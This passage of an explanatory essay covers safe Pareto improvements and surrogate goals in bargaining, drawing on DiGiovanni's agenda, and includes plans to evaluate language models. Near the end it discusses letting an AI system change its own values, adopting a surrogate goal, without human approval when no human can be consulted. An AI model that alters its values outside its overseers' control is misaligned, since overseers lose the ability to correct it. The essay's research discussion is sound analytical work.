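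Participation independence means that a player, Bob, makes the same demands as he would if the other player, Alice, had not joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence concerns what Bob expects Alice to do. It means that he makes the same demands as he would if he had known, before setting them, that she would not join.

In DiGiovanni's provisional formal version, f is the SPI, p_i is the program that player i chooses as its input, and d(q) stands for the demands that a program q makes. Both conditions first require the SPI to preserve demands:

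d(f_i(p_i)) = d(p_i) for every player i.

Participation independence and foreknowledge independence each compare p_i with the program that player i would have chosen in a different situation. In the first, the other players use their original programs p_j instead of the improved versions f_j(p_j). In the second, player i believes that the others will use their original programs.

A player can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni's example is an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that the other side would not. This could happen if, for example, Bob has to fix his demand before he learns whether Alice has joined. Suppose he thinks she has an 88% chance of demanding 40 and a 12% chance of demanding 50. He also thinks she is 90% likely to join, so he expects to lose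 5 on average from a clash. Demanding 60 then gives him 0.88 × 60 − 0.12 × 5 = 52.2, compared with 50 from a safe demand of 50. If he had known that she wouldn't join, demanding 60 would have given him 0.88 × 60 − 0.12 × 50 = 46.8, so he would have demanded 50.

The table gives Alice's payoff first:

| | Alice demands 40 | Alice demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob knows she won't join, so he demands 50** | 40, 50 | 50, 50 |
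| **Bob demands 60 and she joins** | 40, 60 | 0, 0 |
| **Bob demands 60 and she doesn't join** | 40, 60 | −50, −50 |

Under participation independence, Alice's decision to join has no effect on Bob's demand, so joining never weakens her position, and it spares her a war if they clash. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, renegotiation programs meet this condition automatically, because each player chooses a program without seeing the other's and the program keeps its original demand. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, this makes each player willing to renegotiate.

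It isn't enough to protect Alice from the effects of Bob's expectations. If she demands 50, she is better off if he never expected her to join. DiGiovanni writes that the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage of foreknowledge independence is that an SPI can't backfire on people who don't use it. If Bob sets his demand as if he couldn't rely on the SPI, he asks for 50, and Alice is in no danger of war if she stays out. If he relies on the SPI and she stays out, she faces war whenever she demands 50.

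Foreknowledge independence has a further benefit when Alice can speak first. If she plans to demand 50, she gains by announcing early and irrevocably that she will never join an SPI, because Bob will then ask for 50. She has no such incentive if Bob's demands meet the condition. But Bob then expects 50 instead of 52.2, so he has a reason to meet it only if people would otherwise refuse to deal with him or rule out SPIs in advance.

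Foreknowledge independence is also much harder to define outside a small game. Bob's demand may depend on the army he built, whom he hired and what he promised his voters, and he may have made those decisions expecting SPIs to be available. To work out what he would have demanded without that expectation, we would also have to work out how he would have made those earlier decisions.

### Better than the default, but not better than everything

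Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which DiGiovanni calls the justification gap. Showing that an SPI is better than one default doesn't show that it is better than every alternative to that default.

In the Demand Game, the SPI is safe compared with the parliaments' default instructions, however the commissions play. But a parliament could instead publicly order its commission to raise an army and demand the desert whatever happens. If Aliceland's parliament did this, and Bobbesia's commission saw the order and yielded, Aliceland would get 2, whereas under the SPI it might have got 0.

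Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the SPI and Γ* some third set of instructions. For every way Π in which the representatives might play, the SPI guarantees that

u_i(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u_i(Π(Γ)),

but it does not guarantee that

u_i(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u_i(Π(Γ*)).

Aliceland still needs a reason to expect Bobbesia to choose the matching instruction. The earlier equilibrium result shows only that Aliceland can't gain by giving a different instruction once Bobbesia has made that choice.

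Bob's choice between 40 and 70 has the same structure. If by default he demands 40 and risks war, the SPI keeps his demand at 40 and removes the risk of war. This is at least as good for him as the default, but demanding 70 with the fallback in place is better than both.

One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves any way of bargaining, so that no default has a special status. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this with renegotiation programs. If Aliceland's best alternative is a program that always demands the desert, that program also has a renegotiating version, which is at least as good whenever both sides renegotiate in the same way. The SPI doesn't leave out any better strategy, because it can take that strategy as its starting point.

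DiGiovanni distinguishes Oesterheld's question from the question of when players who could improve on any strategy would prefer, in advance, to do so. The assumptions about beliefs are meant to answer the second question. Under them, Alice has a reason to renegotiate if Bob demands 70, since she would rather get 0 than −50, but Bob can still choose to demand 70 in the first place.

Oesterheld's other proposal, decision factorization, is to split the decision into stages. Suppose Bob leaves the bargaining to an AI system. In the first stage, he decides only whether to give it a surrogate goal, so that it treats a harmless clash as being as bad as a war. In the second stage, the system chooses its demand. With a 65% chance that Alice yields, the system values a demand of 70 at 28 and a demand of 40 at 40, so it asks for 40, just as it would have without the surrogate goal. Bob's choice in the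 first stage therefore doesn't change the demand, and giving the system the surrogate goal is at least as good as not doing so.

The argument works only if the stages are separate. Bob loses nothing in a harmless clash, so he would like to fix the demand at 70 first and adopt the surrogate goal afterwards. If Alice didn't react, this would give him 45.5 instead of 40. Staging the decision therefore requires a way to stop him from setting demands early, or a way for Alice to see that he has done so and refuse to take part.

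### When one side commits first

The existing results assume that the parties commit independently, but a player who moves second can see whether the other has joined an SPI. Suppose Alice publicly joins, and Bob, who still thinks she is 65% likely to yield, then demands 70. Had she refused to join, he would have demanded 40. If Alice plans to demand 60, she gets 0 by joining and 60 by refusing. Participation independence was automatic when both chose at once, but it now restricts how Bob sets his demand. He can meet it by binding himself to a demand before she decides, or by showing her how he will choose it.

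DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but says that this needs more precise checking. When commitments aren't simultaneous, a player may expect to influence others by announcing one first. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself. Alice could then deny Bob the fallback if he had raised his demand because he expected to receive it, even if his program treated everyone alike. This would let her enforce foreknowledge independence directly, but she would need to know far more about Bob than she could learn from reading his program.

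### Checking what the other side would have done

Alice can't tell from Bob's demand why he made it. Suppose two possible Bobs each demand 70 after agreeing to an SPI. The first thinks Alice is 80% likely to yield. He would have demanded 70 even if a clash meant war, because that gives him 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 50 = 46 on average. The second thinks she is 65% likely to yield and would have demanded 40 if a clash meant war. If Alice demands 60, the SPI saves her from a war with the first Bob but makes her lose 60 units with the second. She would like to agree to the SPI only with the first, but both make the same demand.

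She needs a verifiable counterfactual, meaning reliable information about what Bob would have done if she had acted differently. In a program game, she can get it by running his program on a version of hers that doesn't renegotiate. If his program demands 70 from that version too, her participation hasn't raised the demand.

This test can't show whether Bob wrote the program expecting her to join. Even the less confident Bob does better by submitting a program that demands 70 from everyone if he is more than about 69% sure that she will join. That program passes the test, but he would not have written it if he had known she would stay out. The earlier case, in which Bob refuses a 60–40 split from everyone because most people offer a fallback, fails foreknowledge independence in the same way.

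Few real parties can run each other's decision procedures. DiGiovanni proposes studying whether surrogate goals could replace this kind of check. If Bob gives an AI system a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, Alice might only have to verify that its goals have changed. She wouldn't need to know what it would have demanded in other circumstances, because a system that treats a harmless clash as being as bad as a war has no reason to ask for more. The delegation has to be complete, because if Bob can overrule the system, the demands depend on him, and he needs only 57% confidence to ask for 70, whereas the system needs 75%.

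Whether this would work is an open question. Alice would still need to inspect the system's goals and know that Bob hadn't shaped its bargaining habits in some other way, such as by training it to be stubborn before adding the surrogate goal.

### Judging people by whether they join

The argument that nobody would punish an SPI user assumes that each side responds to detailed information about the other. But Bob may fear that responding to details would make him easy to exploit, and so look only at whether Alice uses SPIs at all. If she offers a fallback only to people who don't bargain harder against SPI users, that condition won't deter him from bargaining harder, because he ignores it.

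Suppose Bob doesn't use SPIs himself, so any clash leads to war. He believes that 80% of SPI users yield to a demand of 70, but only 60% of others do. Demanding 70 gives him 46 on average against SPI users and 22 against others, so he demands 70 from SPI users and 40 from everyone else. An Alice who insists on 60 gets 60 if she isn't an SPI user and −50 if she is.

She can't solve this by being tough herself, because Bob is responding to the group. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* illustrates this with a fighter who claims to mind a tap on the chest. An individual's real policy matters less when opponents rely on what they know about people in general. The problem would shrink if more tough bargainers adopted SPIs. Once fewer than 75% of SPI users yielded, Bob would do better to ask them for 40 as well. Early adopters are therefore the most exposed to this problem, especially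 if they are known for avoiding conflict.

DiGiovanni lists this as an objection whose strength is still to be determined. That depends on how much an agent loses by ignoring details. With these beliefs, Bob goes to war with one in five SPI users. If he could recognise which users would stand firm, he could avoid all of those wars and still ask the rest for 70.

### Losing the option

Even if SPIs would benefit everyone, parties might rule them out before anyone uses them. DiGiovanni calls this lock-out and distinguishes two forms. An early decision can remove the other side's reason to agree to an SPI, or it can prevent an agent from carrying one out.

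Setting demands too early is an example of the former. Suppose Bob's government locks a future AI negotiator into demanding 70, intending to give it a surrogate goal later. The government chooses this demand knowing that the surrogate goal will make clashes harmless. If the surrogate goal came first, the negotiator would choose the demand itself and would treat a clash as a real loss. Alice may be unwilling to join in if the demand came first, and by then nobody can change the demand.

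Whether surrogate goals must precede all other bargaining commitments depends partly on which kind of independence other parties require. If they require only participation independence, the locked demand could be acceptable, because the negotiator asks for 70 whether or not Alice joins. The demand fails foreknowledge independence if the government would have chosen 40 had it known that she would stay out. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, developers may have to decide about surrogate goals before they settle how their AI systems bargain, and may have less time to do so than they think.

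The order in which parties commit could matter for other kinds of SPI too. If it is harder to give others a reason to join an SPI once somebody has committed, a party that waits while its rivals commit might lose the chance of one. Hurrying is also risky, since hasty commitments are the main danger in a commitment race. A general rule against early commitments could prevent reckless demands, but it could also delay the commitments that make an SPI possible.

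Rules written for other purposes can have the second effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against the system drifting from its intended goals. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have added an exception allowing surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

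The exception would apply only in extreme circumstances, which limits both its risk and its usefulness. The system would have to judge for itself that nobody was left to ask and that the change was a surrogate goal, and a mistake about either could defeat the purpose of the original rule. The original rule doesn't block every SPI. A renegotiation program doesn't change the agent's values, and an agent can have a policy of treating surrogate threats like real ones without coming to care about them. Developers who want to keep SPIs available might find it easier to permit such policies than changes of values.

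The agenda proposes collecting cases like these and turning them into a short checklist of risk factors for developers and AI systems. DiGiovanni acknowledges that a checklist would help little if most of the danger comes from commitment races, which are hard to influence, or from ignorance of SPIs, which good explanatory material could fix.

### Testing language models

The same agenda, published in April 2026, includes a plan to find out whether current language models already make these mistakes. The tests look for two kinds of failure in what models do:

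- recommending or making commitments that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them;
- failing to suggest or use an SPI in a situation where one is clearly advisable.

They also look for four kinds of failure in how models think:

- getting factual questions about SPIs wrong after reading a definition;
- reasoning badly about them, for instance by rejecting an SPI because of a confusion about the other side's incentives;
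- being overconfident about questions on which experts disagree;
- making a high-stakes decision without looking into such mechanisms first, despite having the time and tools to do so.

DiGiovanni plans to test models first in ordinary conversations, then in negotiations where they delegate to other agents, and later in more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers will also check whether simple remedies help, such as giving a model reading material about SPIs. They hope to share clear examples of failure with safety teams at AI companies.

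The plan covers only unambiguous failures. A model that refuses an SPI may have a legitimate reason, as Alice does when joining would raise Bob's demand, so training models on a test that counted every refusal as an error would make them exploitable. Attempts to change how models bargain in general could also have large unintended effects. However, DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how much we can learn about later models from the behaviour of today's.

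DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes a workflow for such tests, the next steps after some initial attempts, and a rough standard for what counts as an unambiguous failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on early tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no failure rates. The organisation is also building a benchmark for how well models understand and reason about SPIs, and says a shortage of people is holding the work back.

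The only other evidence is informal. In the agenda, DiGiovanni describes the models of early 2026 as mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though helpful with some tasks. This is one research group's experience, and newer models have since overtaken those models. The experience also concerns research on SPIs, which is harder than recognising that a milder fallback would be worth having.

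### Would capable agents do this unaided?

A common objection to this work is that AI systems intelligent enough to cause a catastrophic conflict would also be intelligent enough to discover SPIs. The incentive to adopt them is strong, since each side would give up only the harm from failed bargaining. Even a system with bad goals would benefit, so DiGiovanni sees no clear reason for it to sabotage research on SPIs.

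DiGiovanni agrees that AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. AI systems may improve in other ways without getting better at reasoning carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. More importantly, a capable system can't undo a binding commitment that a less capable predecessor or a human has already made. SPIs might also come into use too late, after the first serious conflicts have begun. The agenda gives this possibility less weight because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to adopt SPIs early.

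Some sceptics go further and think that work on SPIs has little value. They think researchers should concentrate on the foundations of decision theory and game theory, because AI systems will find SPIs or something better if that research succeeds, and adding SPIs by hand won't help much if it fails. This view is most convincing when the obstacle is poor reasoning, since better foundations would improve every decision a system makes. It is less convincing when the obstacle is the order of events. With a perfect theory, Bob's negotiator would recognise that it should have had a surrogate goal before anyone fixed its demand at 70, but it would still have to demand 70.

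The two approaches also overlap, because a system's view of decision theory could affect whether it would choose to use SPIs. DiGiovanni notes that a system doesn't necessarily correct such views as it becomes more capable. It may judge a new principle by the principles it already holds, so the attitudes of early systems and their developers could influence what later systems choose, even if nobody has made those attitudes permanent.
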